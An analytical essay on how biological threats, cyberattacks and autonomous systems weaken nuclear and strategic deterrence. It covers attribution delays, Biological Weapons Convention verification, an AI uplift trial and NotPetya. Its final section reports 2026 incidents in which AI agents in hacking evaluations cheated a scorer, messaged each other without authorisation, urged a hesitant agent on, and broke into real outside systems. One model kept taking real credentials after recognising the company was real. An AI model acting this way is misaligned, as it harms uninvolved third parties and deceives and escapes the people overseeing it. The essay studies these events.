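# Biological threats, autonomous systems and deterrence: how catastrophic risks cross borders and interact

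## The argument and the ideas behind it

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would not be worth it. During the Cold War, strategists in Washington and Moscow relied mainly on deterrence to keep the two sides from using nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state still relies on it. A growing literature argues that three other kinds of danger now make it less dependable: biological threats (natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks with disease), attacks on computer networks, and autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that select and carry out actions without a human approving each one. The worry is partly about each danger alone, but mostly about how they interact and what would happen if one of them affected the nuclear balance.

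*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project scientists, gives a fairly careful version of the argument. It looks at artificial intelligence in biology, cyberspace, nuclear forces and the military, and argues that the risk comes from how capable tools interact with the institutions and infrastructure around them, rather than from any one of these fields. *Deterrence Is Not Enough in the Age of Synthetic Asymmetry*, an essay in the national-security trade publication The Cipher Brief, is one of the blunter versions. It treats Cold War deterrence as simply failing once attackers are small, deniable and hard to retaliate against.

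Reduced to its steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Biological, cyber and autonomous-system hazards cross borders.
2. They interact across domains, so that harm in one changes the chance or the severity of harm in another.
3. Deterrence needs an identifiable attacker, a clear threshold, a credible threat, time to decide and an opponent whom threats can influence.
4. Interaction between the hazards weakens several of these conditions at once.
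5. So stability that rests on deterrence is harder to keep.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, since infections travel with people and malicious software spreads through whatever connections it finds. The third is close to textbook material, though authors stress different parts of it. Mauroni (2021), in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19*, writing as director of a US Air Force centre for deterrence studies, says deterrence requires a real capability, a credible intention to use it, and an adversary who notices both. The Federation of American Scientists adds reliable signalling and enough time to deliberate. Deterrence also needs a clear threshold, because a government that does not know where the line is cannot easily be sure that it is staying on the right side of it. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research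 Institute, points out that states have not settled which cyber operations or acts of electronic interference count as a "use of force" under international law.

The contested premises are 2, that the hazards interact enough to matter, and 4, that their interaction weakens deterrence in several places at once.

Some domains are coupled, meaning that an attack or failure in one changes the danger in another. In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 cheap drones, trained with the help of AI, against airfields deep inside Russia. As Wan recounts, the apparent target was the bombers that had been firing cruise missiles at Ukraine, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the aircraft they disabled could also carry nuclear weapons. A conventional operation by a state with no nuclear weapons had therefore reduced a nuclear force. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but Russian officials did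 not, and no such response came. This case supports the claim that risks in different domains interact, but a single case is little evidence of how often such interactions end badly.

The evidence that catastrophic risks interact is thinnest for biological threats. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies and strategic stability, name cyber, AI, space-based and advanced conventional weapons as today's emerging military technologies, but do not include disease. Extending the argument to biological threats requires separate evidence that an outbreak can disturb a military balance, or that a military crisis can make an outbreak worse, because work on satellites and missiles does not establish either.

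The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) lists plausible ways that military AI weakens deterrence, including a loss of confidence in the ability to strike back, new weaknesses in command systems and more false alarms in early-warning systems. Trinkunas and Lin, though pessimistic over the short to medium term, also describe several ways that technology can reduce the risk of nuclear war. Better cybersecurity protects the networks through which leaders control their forces. Spying on an opponent's networks can show that the opponent is not preparing to attack. Satellites give leaders more time, and precise long-range conventional weapons give them an alternative to using nuclear weapons in a crisis. Trinkunas and Lin also note that drones, cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles in the Ukraine war have not so far contributed to any nuclear escalation. They cite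 the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who doubts that technology matters more than politics in deciding how likely nuclear war is. If Kroenig is right, premise 4 could be true without mattering much.

The premises support only the comparative claim "harder to keep", which is compatible with deterrence working nearly all the time. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this, saying that AI-enabled military systems "do not eliminate the logic of deterrence" and that instability is not inevitable.

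### What counts as catastrophic

Most of the events in this debate so far, such as a raid on an airfield or a worm in an industrial plant, are nowhere near a threat to humanity. Whether the dangers could grow that large depends partly on what "that large" means, and here the definitions vary a lot. A global catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of an event that does serious harm to people worldwide. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review from Cambridge for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, collect the thresholds that authors have proposed:

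| Proposed by | Threshold for a global catastrophe | Deaths, for a population of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss | 10 million |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2016 | At least 10% of the world's population | 800 million |
| Kemp and colleagues, 2022 | At least 25%, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food | 2 billion |

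The highest threshold is 200 times the lowest. Covid-19 falls just short of the lowest mortality threshold if we count the 7 million recorded deaths, but easily passes it on the upper estimate of 20 million. Both figures are far below 10% of the population. The 1918 influenza also falls well short of 10%, since even the highest estimate of 100 million deaths was 5.4% of everyone then alive. The Black Death is one of the very few events in history that Sundaram and Mani would count as passing the 10% threshold.

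They call the 10 million and 10% figures arbitrary, which seems fair. Kemp and colleagues at least have a reason for their higher number, which is meant to separate unprecedented catastrophes from ones humanity has already been through. Other definitions don't use a death toll. Baum and Handoh define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system, and a widely accepted definition of catastrophic biological risk depends on whether governments and the private sector could together still control the disaster. These definitions suit an argument about interaction better because they include moderate shocks that become catastrophes through the failures that follow. They are also much harder to apply, since nobody knows in advance how resilient the system is. The 10% threshold is the most common shorthand and is good enough here.

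Existential risks are the subset of global catastrophic risks that threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term, defined an existential risk in 2002 as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord defines it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under either definition, a war or pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. Most global catastrophic risks are not existential. Extinction does not appear in the four premises or the conclusion, and an argument from "deterrence is harder" to "humanity may not survive" would need several more steps.

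### Punishment, denial and the Cold War model

There are two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker afterwards, badly enough to outweigh whatever the attack gained. For example, a state might threaten to bomb the capital of anyone who invades. Deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to achieve its aim, through defences such as a fortified border, hardened targets or a quick recovery.

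Mauroni observes that deterrence depends on how the attacker sees the costs and benefits, however mistakenly, so a defender with overwhelming force can still fail to deter someone who does not believe in it. Mauroni adds that deterrence requires an actor who can reason. Threats cannot stop a virus from jumping between species or prevent a laboratory accident. A large share of biological danger was therefore always beyond the reach of deterrence, even before considering how risks interact, and it would be a mistake to count that share as a new failure.

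Deterrence is supposed to produce strategic stability between rivals. Trinkunas and Lin define this as a situation in which each rival deters the other and neither has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Wan uses a definition from James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, that combines crisis stability, where no one has an incentive to launch a nuclear attack, with arms race stability, where no one has an incentive to build up nuclear forces. The second part is worth keeping because two states could get through every crisis safely and still be unstable in Acton's sense if each keeps adding weapons for fear of the other.

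The reference case for deterrence is the United States and the Soviet Union. Each expected that enough of its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Neither side could gain by striking first. This effect depended on whether the weapons would survive and reach their targets, as well as on their number. Ten bombers that would certainly get through might deter better than a thousand that an enemy could destroy on the ground.

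The reasoning was simpler than it would be today, partly because there were two main players and each knew who the other was. Escalation followed what Al Majalla's *The Age of Strategic Instability* describes as a fairly linear ladder, and the step from conventional to nuclear weapons was visible. As Trinkunas and Lin point out, planners also generally assumed that only nuclear weapons could destroy nuclear forces. On that assumption, neither side could try to disarm the other without plainly taking the most dangerous step, the use of nuclear weapons.

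Cold War deterrence came close to failing several times, which writers who compare the present with that period sometimes forget. Trinkunas and Lin retell one case from Scott Sagan's history of such accidents. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear set off the perimeter alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. In 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported an American attack that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded them. In both cases the second-strike forces were intact and the threats entirely credible, but the condition about time nearly failed because people had only minutes to work out whether a machine was right.

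The historian Francis Gavin argues that the United States never truly accepted that Soviet weapons should deter it, and that it drew up war plans aimed at winning. So the model describes how two superpowers could have had no reason to strike first, but it only partly fits their actual plans.

### A simple condition for deterrence

It helps to write the reasoning down as a small piece of arithmetic. Schaub (2009), who works on theories of coercion, describes deterrence as a comparison that the adversary makes between two expected values, one for defiance and one for compliance. The threat works if it pushes the first below the second. Suppose that holding back is worth zero to the attacker. An attack is then worth the chance of success times the benefit, minus the expected cost of retaliation, and deterrence holds when

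s × B < a × r × C

with the following meanings and, for a baseline, the following values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that the attack succeeds | 0.5 |
| B | Benefit to the attacker if it does | 100 |
| a | Chance that the defender correctly identifies the attacker | 0.9 |
| r | Chance that the defender, having done so, retaliates | 0.8 |
| C | Cost of that retaliation to the attacker | 100 |

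The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and only the size of B relative to C matters. The left side is 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. The attacker expects to lose 22 more than it gains, so it does not attack.

Deterrence by denial lowers s, the chance of success, which shrinks the left side of the inequality. Deterrence by punishment enlarges the right side by raising C or by making retaliation more certain. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, builds a more elaborate model in which a defender's spending on punishment raises the aggressor's costs proportionately, while spending on denial raises the chance of stopping the attack disproportionately. The same amount of money may therefore buy a different amount of safety depending on which of the two it funds.

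The inequality also shows why premise 4 includes the words "at once". Because a and r multiply, a modest fall in both lowers the right side more than the same fall in either alone, and poor attribution lowers the whole right side however terrible the threatened retaliation. Attackers also differ in how much they value success. One who valued it at 150 instead of 100 would get 75 on the left and go ahead, even though nothing about the defender had changed.

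Two of the five conditions in premise 3 do not appear in the formula. One is an opponent whom threats can influence. The formula assumes that someone is weighing costs, which a virus or a program that has run beyond its operators' intentions does not do. Trinkunas and Lin would go further, since they regard the presumption of rational decision-makers as untenable even for human leaders under stress. That does not seem a sufficient reason to discard the formula, because a leader who weighs costs badly still weighs them. The formula remains a fair guide to whether a change strengthens or weakens deterrence, but a poor guide to what one frightened person will do.

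The other condition missing from the formula is time. The formula values holding back at zero, which is reasonable in a quiet year, but in a crisis a leader may think that waiting is dangerous. Suppose the leader sees a 30% chance that the rival is about to strike first, which would mean a loss of 100. Holding back is now worth −30, while attacking is still worth 50 − 72 = −22. Attacking has become the better option, even though all five baseline numbers are unchanged.

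## Biological threats: spread, concealment and slow attribution

The inequality for deterrence assumes that the defender knows an attack has happened. A missile strike is obvious within minutes, but a defender might need weeks to detect the deliberate release of a pathogen and might never be certain that it was an attack.

A biological attack has six stages. Someone does the laboratory work, usually under cover of a legitimate activity, and then releases the agent. The first people infected feel well during the incubation period, and the disease spreads from them to others. Eventually a doctor or laboratory notices something unusual. Only then can anyone begin attribution, which means establishing who caused the event and whether they meant to. Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents join this sequence partway through and can look much like an attack to a foreign government.

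### Work hidden inside legitimate research

The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids its 189 parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents for offensive use, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). The treaty's full title, given in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), also covers the destruction of existing weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons.

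Whether the ban applies depends on the purpose of the work, which is very hard to observe from abroad. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, points out that the equipment that makes vaccines could also serve military research. A foreign government can photograph the buildings, read the published papers and perhaps follow some of the purchases, but all of these might look the same in a vaccine programme and a weapons programme.

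Sometimes even the staff of a secret weapons programme don't know its purpose. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention while its Biopreparat organisation worked on producing and weaponising pathogens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude AI models, says that Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers and that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after being promoted into an inner circle. An inspector who interviewed junior staff would therefore have heard honest and reassuring answers.

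The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or verification system, only voluntary annual declarations, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation that carries out inspections. According to Fakti, governments worry that inspections would expose sensitive data from medicine and the biotechnology industry. Negotiators spent years on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

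A working group has been trying again since 2022. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings since 2006, records that by August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text. They had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, and because the group works by consensus, any delegation could still block agreement. Even an agreement would not bring inspectors soon, because much of the text on verification concerns what future discussions of verification might cover. The next Review Conference is due in 2027 and the one after that in 2032.

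Without verification, an innocent state also has no good way to clear its name. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaching the Convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that he offered no documented evidence. But the Convention has no inspectors who could visit the laboratories and settle the matter, so the accusation can circulate indefinitely.

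Even so, Guthrie makes a reasonable case for the Convention. Biological weapons did not become widespread over the past half-century, despite the fears of many commentators, and Guthrie gives the treaty a major part of the credit. This is probably right, although the treaty provides no way to detect cheating and so is a poor guide to how much has occurred.

### From release to detection

The release of a biological agent produces no flash as a missile launch does, and it may leave nothing to find at the scene. Chemical weapons usually harm people within seconds or minutes, while biological agents take hours, days or even weeks. If the agent is contagious, infected people go to work and catch flights in the meantime. During this period, the attacker may be the only one who knows that anything has happened.

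The delay matters because new cases can grow exponentially. Suppose ten people catch a disease, each case infects 2.5 others on average, and each round of infection (a "generation") takes five days. Generation n then has 10 × 2.5ⁿ new cases.

| Day | Generation | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 2 | 63 |
| 15 | 3 | 156 |
| 20 | 4 | 391 |
| 25 | 5 | 977 |
| 30 | 6 | 2,441 |

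The sixth generation has about 2,440 new cases, bringing the total to about 4,060. New cases double roughly every four days, so an outbreak detected on day 15 is about one-sixteenth the size it would be on day 30. The number of people each case infects also matters greatly. If it were 1.25 instead of 2.5, the sixth generation would have only 38 cases.

Real outbreaks are less regular than this example. Most of the ten people might infect nobody while one infects twenty, and many small outbreaks die out by chance. People also change their behaviour once they are frightened. The example describes an outbreak that nobody has noticed yet in a population without immunity, the situation that matters for detection.

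Doctors are unlikely to recognize an outbreak from ten people with a fever scattered across several hospitals. A foreign government would probably learn of the outbreak only after the affected country had noticed it and chosen to report it, and an attack on that country's hospital networks could delay the report further.

Governments can also miss mistakes in their own laboratories. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2015 that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax by mistake. *Secret U.S. Army Lab Shipped Live Anthrax to 194 Facilities Worldwide*, from the commentator's newsletter Malone News, recounts that staff had tried to kill the samples before shipping them and had repeatedly failed. The shipments went on for about a decade and reached nine foreign countries. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, which is partly why the mistake went unnoticed until a commercial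 laboratory in Maryland tested one of the shipments.

### Who did it, and did they mean to?

Attribution takes far longer than detection, at least in the two best-known modern cases.

The first is the anthrax letters of 2001, when someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The earliest postmarks were dated 18 September, and doctors confirmed the first case 16 days later, on 4 October. In that time, the outbreak in the worked example would have gone through three generations. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the delay did much less harm than it would have with a contagious disease.

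The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, even though they were plainly deliberate, the envelopes were physical evidence, and the crime took place in a country with enormous police resources and plenty of anthrax experts. In August 2008 it identified Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's own institute for infectious diseases, who had died a few days earlier. It closed the case in 2010. Even Malone News, which is sceptical of the official story, agrees that five people died, that the FBI held Ivins responsible, and that a 2011 National Academy of Sciences review found the scientific evidence insufficient to establish this. The FBI also had non-scientific evidence, but no court tested it because Ivins was dead.

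The origin of COVID-19 has been harder to trace and is still an open question. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan in late 2019. According to WHO (2025), the World Health Organization's member states asked it in late 2020 to study where the virus came from. A joint team of international and Chinese experts worked in China in January and February 2021, more than a year after the first cases, whereas the worked example above took one month to reach its sixth generation. The team published its report in March.

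WHO then set up a standing panel of 27 independent experts, which met 52 times and reported in June 2022 and June 2025. The panel concluded that the weight of available evidence suggests the virus spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but said it lacked much of the information it needed. China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories, all of which WHO had requested. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, said neither WHO nor the panel had seen other governments' intelligence reports on the virus's origin. He said all hypotheses, including a laboratory leak, therefore "must remain on the table".

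COVID-19 is a limited guide to attributing a biological attack. The two main hypotheses are a natural spillover and an accident, so the panel was not trying to identify an attacker. The case does show that attribution can stall when investigators lack access, even if the science is good. A government suspected of an attack would have much stronger reasons to withhold its records than China had in 2020.

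These are only two cases, and neither was an attack by one state on another. A state attack might be easier to trace in some ways, since it would need more people and money, and some of those people might talk, as Alibek did. An intelligence agency might also be confident who was responsible long before it could prove it in public. Still, a government that had to convince its allies before retaliating would need proof, and the record suggests that proof takes years.

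The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons under rules that the General Assembly approved in 1990. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, asked for a review of those rules in October 2026, arguing that the core principles and procedures have not changed since 1990. A review could modernise the procedure, or it could give the countries most likely to face an investigation a chance to weaken it. Some delegates Guthrie spoke to in Geneva wondered whether another forum might do more than the Convention to control biological weapons. He suggests the 1925 Protocol as the obvious candidate, since investigations of alleged use would fall within it.

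### Blowback

Slow attribution is less alarming if states are not keen to use disease as a weapon, and the risk of blowback (harm to the side that used the weapon) is one reason to think they are not. After a few generations of transmission, an attacker can no longer control where a contagious disease goes, and infected people may carry it to the attacker's own cities, army and trading partners.

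Blowback fits into the earlier inequality as an extra expected cost, H, on the right-hand side:

s × B < a × r × C + H

The attacker suffers H even if nobody works out who was responsible, so H does not depend on a (the chance of correct attribution) or r (the chance of retaliation). Suppose a falls from its baseline of 0.9 to 0.2, which might be realistic for a disguised release, with the other baseline values unchanged. The expected loss from retaliation then falls from 72 to 16, while the attack is still worth 50, so deterrence holds only if the attacker expects to lose more than 34 from blowback. These numbers are still illustrative, but a state with open borders and no special protection could easily expect a contagious disease to do it more harm than that.

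H is small in several situations. Some agents hardly spread between people, so the attacker can limit the harm fairly well. This was true of the anthrax letters and of a 1984 attack described in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, when members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella to incapacitate people. In both cases the attackers lived in the country they were attacking. An attack on crops or livestock would do little harm to the attacker's own country if it does not raise them.

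A state might also expect to protect its own side with a vaccine. Vaccinating an entire population against an obscure disease would be difficult to hide and would give other governments good reason to suspect an attack. Vaccinating only an army or a ruling circle would be easier, so blowback restrains a regime less if it cares little about everyone else. Some groups would welcome a catastrophe or expect to escape its effects. For them, H may be close to zero or even negative.

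H also depends on what the attacker believes. Fear of blowback does not restrain a leader whose scientists promise that an agent will not spread beyond its target, even if the scientists are wrong. Biopreparat suggests that this fear restrains the use of biological weapons more than their development. The Soviet Union had as much reason as anyone to fear an epidemic, but it employed thousands of people on the programme anyway. A stockpile that its owner never intends to use can still leak or pass to someone with different intentions.

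### How much AI adds

AI might change this picture mainly by increasing the number of people who can get through the first stage. This depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI help than without it. AI models do very well in written tests of biological knowledge, but until 2026 there was little public evidence on whether that helps someone working in a laboratory.

The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, and were given goals but no instructions. All of them could use the internet,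 and half could also use the leading AI models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) that ordinary users would face.

The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

This null result is weak because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Given the actual completion rates, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

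The secondary results, however, slightly favor the AI group. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all of the data in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that AI was useful.

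The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models at least tripled a novice's chances of success on tasks like these. It can't rule out a smaller benefit, and it does not directly apply to trained biologists, who can tell when a model is wrong and ask better questions. The trial was easier than reality in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate worst-case risk.

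The bigger problem is the age of the models, since the trial ended in August 2025 and nobody seems to have published a comparable one with 2026 models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that general AI systems combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that do not show up when each is tested alone. The Forum, an industry body, also helped to fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

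For the newer models, most of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell them. A model crosses Anthropic's first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's findings, Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it. The company applied extra safeguards and put the remaining risk of catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". The second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

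These findings are compatible with the trial. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, which some of the trial's participants used, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company said it could no longer give that assurance for current models. But a capability threshold is a judgement about what a model could help someone do, and Hong and colleagues measured what people did. Their trial is a good reason to expect some gap between the two, but not to expect that the gap has stayed the same size.

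Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. All the researchers had hidden their location or identity, and several had links to state programmes. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The work could equally have been for vaccines or other medicines, and Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody. The company's filters confined one researcher to its weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave little more than clerical help. In three other cases the work went ahead largely unhindered, because the filters are designed to stop novices seeking known weapons, and these researchers' work did not fit that description.

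Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity that it linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. The company says its cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats arising from Claude's help. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic withholds the names, countries and organisms. Anthropic could also sell what it recommends, which is restricted access for verified users. Even so, the cases provide evidence about concealment that nothing else here does. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national programme, so Anthropic could see details that a foreign government could not learn from reading the reports.

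### A pandemic with assumed numbers

The most cited scenario of an AI-assisted attack comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington. NTI ran it as a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, with 14 senior participants from government, industry and research. The exercise is easy to misdate because the scenario is set in 2026 and 2027. At the 2026 conference, NTI instead held a roundtable on modernising the Biological Weapons Convention.

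Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, give the full account. An extremist group in an invented country poses as a start-up company, uses AI-based biological design software to engineer a virus, and releases it. The participants discussed three moments in the story:

| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | What the authorities know |
|---|---|---|---|
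| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus shows signs of engineering and they suspect a deliberate release |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | They have identified the group |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Vaccine distribution is beginning and an international inquiry is forming |

The figures come from an epidemiological model of a disease and a release that the organisers invented, so despite their apparent precision they are not a forecast. The exercise gives no probability for them. Severance and colleagues call the scenario plausible, which is reasonable to take seriously as the judgement of people who work to prevent such events. Sixty million deaths, about 0.75% of the world's population, would pass the lowest of the thresholds for a global catastrophe but fall well short of 10%.

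The scenario assumes much faster attribution than in the anthrax investigation, which took almost seven years. Cases appear in several cities at once, which immediately raises suspicion, and the authorities name the culprits within four weeks of the first move, then find confirming evidence at their compound. Quick attribution does not change the outcome, because neither retaliation nor blowback restrains the attackers, who have apocalyptic aims and expect to survive on their well-stocked rural compound.

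The fictional group is also well funded and includes trained microbiologists and virologists. Hong and colleagues' trial tested novices using general-purpose chatbots, so its null result has little bearing on the scenario, which depends on what specialised software could do for experts.

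## Autonomous systems: effects their operators did not choose

Computer programs can also go further than the people who release them intend, so part of the reasoning about blowback applies to them. Three kinds of autonomous system are relevant, and each exceeds its operator's intentions in a different way.

- Self-spreading malware is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine with nobody steering it. It goes wherever it finds software it can infect, so an attack on one country can reach any company that uses the same software or shares a network with a victim. It can't adapt, though, and it stops once people repair or unplug the machines.
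- An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. It picks its own steps, and nobody may have authorised some of them. It needs powerful computers to run on, and whoever controls those can switch it off.
- An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its own targets. It might mistake a friend for an enemy, or provoke an opponent's machines into a response that provokes it in turn. The damage it can do depends on its fuel and ammunition.

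### NotPetya

The costliest case so far began on 27 June 2017, when malware now known as NotPetya started wiping computers across Ukraine. The attackers had hidden it in an update for M.E.Doc, a tax and accounting program that a large share of Ukrainian companies used. The malware displayed a ransom demand but had no working way to restore the files, so paying didn't help.

NotPetya then spread by itself through company networks, many of which crossed borders, so a multinational with a single office in Ukraine could lose computers worldwide within hours. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, put its losses at up to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The malware also reached Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company.

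NotPetya is usually estimated to have caused more than $10 billion in damage. That figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) cites Greenberg's book for a combined cost of more than $14 billion for NotPetya and WannaCry, another self-spreading program of 2017. These figures are rough because nobody has a full set of accounts. Even so, $10 billion is only a thousandth of the $10 trillion in losses that Bostrom and Ćirković would count as a global catastrophe.

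Ukraine's security service accused Russia within days. The British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies involvement. The British and American attribution was much quicker than the FBI's in the anthrax case, which took seven years, but still far too slow for a response that has to come during a crisis.

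It is still unclear whether the attackers intended the damage abroad, misjudged how far the malware would spread, or did not care. Other governments therefore had to decide whether to treat billions of dollars in losses as an attack on their own countries or as spillover from an attack on Ukraine.

### Agents that exceeded their task

The people who created NotPetya intended to harm someone. In July 2026, by contrast, three organisations discovered within ten days of one another that their AI agents had targeted outsiders whom nobody wanted to attack. All three were testing how well AI models can hack, and had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards to do so. They had instructed the agents to break into practice targets.

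OpenAI gives its own account of the largest case in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The other reports are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *Incident Report* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body.

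| Operator | Scale | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,200 agents shared a message board, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face | Agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took limited private data |
| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 test runs | Agents broke into the systems of three organisations |
| AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs | AISI found no resulting real-world harm |

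The two rates are hard to compare because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, whereas AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet.

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break software to retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 caused most of the trouble. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Greenblatt recounts that they worked out a general method of cheating within four hours. They then wrote in their reasoning about the risk that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, most often to learn how the scorer worked. The break-in didn't help them, because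 OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer.

The agents also influenced one another. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: adopting other agents' goals, cheating, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, and communicating without authorisation. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

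Anthropic's cases had a more ordinary cause, a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live. Claude mostly treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In four runs, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its records. It continued even after it recognised in its reasoning that the company was real.

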